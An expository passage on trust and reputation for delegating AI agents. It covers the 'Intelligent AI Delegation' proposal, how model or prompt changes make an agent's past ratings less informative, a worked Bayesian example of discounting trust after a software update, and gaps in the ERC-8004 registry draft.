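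The broadest proposal is Google DeepMind's *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), which cites Castelfranchi and Falcone's 1998 paper for the idea of delegation and adds the transfer of authority and responsibility. Under this proposal, a delegating agent should consider the other agent's current state, such as its workload, its budget and the agents it has passed work on to, as well as its reputation score. The delegating agent should also consider how serious a failure would be, whether anyone could undo it, and how easily it can check the result, so sending an email calls for more safeguards than drafting one. A delegator that knows its own abilities may choose the trustor's alternative of doing the work itself, and for small routine jobs these precautions may take more effort than the job is worth.

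In the scheme Tomašev and colleagues propose, agents bid for a task, and the delegator and the winner sign a contract that software enforces. The contract specifies how to verify the work, the penalty for a breach, and the worker's compensation if the delegator cancels. Tomašev and colleagues worry most about long chains, in which one agent passes a task to a second and the second to a third, each complying without much thought, until nobody is clearly responsible. For irreversible actions, they call for "liability firebreaks", barriers that prevent responsibility from being lost along the chain.

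Much of this resembles the theory of the 1990s and 2000s with contracts added, and the design still needs testing. One of its rules is that a delegator that cannot verify a task's result precisely should split the task into smaller parts until it can verify each of them. That suits software, where each part can have its own test, but it is hard to apply to the translation case. A trustor that cannot read the language is no better at checking one page than fifty, and it could check for consistent terminology only across the whole document. It needs a second translator, whom it must also decide whether to trust.

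### When the agent behind the score changes

Unlike a human translator with twenty years of good work, an agent can be changed over a weekend and keep its name and ratings. Its owner can replace the language model or rewrite the prompt, the standing instructions that tell the model how to behave.

Changing the model version or the prompt can greatly affect an agent's behavior. In *Reasoning and the Trusting Behavior of DeepSeek and GPT*, newer GPT models played the same game differently from older ones. Mannekote and colleagues changed only the prompt, adding the model's own stated beliefs. The correlation between those beliefs and the model's play rose from 0.40 to 1.00 for the smaller Llama model and fell from 0.40 to almost zero for Gemma 2.

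One of Chu and Huang's scenarios shows how a trustor should reason about such a change. A partner is either good at a kind of job, and succeeds 90% of the time, or weak, and succeeds 30% of the time. The trustor begins with a 70% chance that it is good. After one success, Bayes' rule raises this to

$$\frac{0.7 \times 0.9}{0.7 \times 0.9 + 0.3 \times 0.3} = 0.875.$$

Then the partner's software changes. With probability 0.4 the change redraws the partner's quality at even odds, and otherwise it has no effect. The trustor cannot see which happened, so its estimate becomes

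$$0.6 \times 0.875 + 0.4 \times 0.5 = 0.725,$$

and the chance that the next job succeeds is 0.9 × 0.725 + 0.3 × 0.275 = 0.735. A failure would cost 12, so delegating has an expected loss of 3.18. A backup that guarantees the job costs 3.5, and the trustor should still delegate. If the chance of a redraw were above about 52%, it should buy the backup.

The same reasoning applies to the translator with 18 good reports and 2 bad ones. Its score of 0.864 is high enough for the first document, which requires 0.8. If it announces a new model that the trustor knows nothing about and would give an even chance of success, a chance of about 18% that the old record no longer applies is enough to lower the estimate below 0.8. If agents running the new model succeed 75% of the time elsewhere, the trustor can accept a chance of up to 56% that the record no longer applies. What the trustor knows about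 the new model in general now matters more than the agent's own history, much as knowledge of paediatricians helped the simulated patients whose doctors kept leaving. But thousands of agents may run on the same model, and Tomašev and colleagues warn that too little variety among trustees makes failures more likely to coincide.

None of the scoring formulas of the 2000s handles changes to an agent well. The beta system's forgetting factor fades old reports only as new ones arrive, so an agent that changed yesterday keeps its old score until customers have rated its new behavior. A registry's operator could cut the weight of earlier ratings whenever the model changes, and cut it less for a small edit to the prompt, but only if the operator knows about the change.

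ERC-8004, a draft Ethereum standard, offers little help in telling whether an agent has changed since it was rated. A rating can include the skill and the task, but the format has no standard field for the model or the prompt. The version numbers in an agent's description are for the communication protocols it uses. The blockchain records when an owner points the registry to a new description, so a cautious client could discount ratings from before that date. But the owner can swap the model behind the same web address without updating the registry. The owner can also transfer the identity to somebody else, and the ratings go with it because they are attached to the identity number. Proofs of which program produced a result, one of the stronger checks the designers planned, might partly solve this problem once agents use them.

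Some information about an agent still applies after its model changes. Alice is still responsible for her agent after she updates it, and if she tests every new version first and compensates customers when a job fails, they have good reason to expect the same next time. A registry that rated owners separately from their agents' work could keep the owner's rating through an update, as long as it started a new one when the agent was sold.
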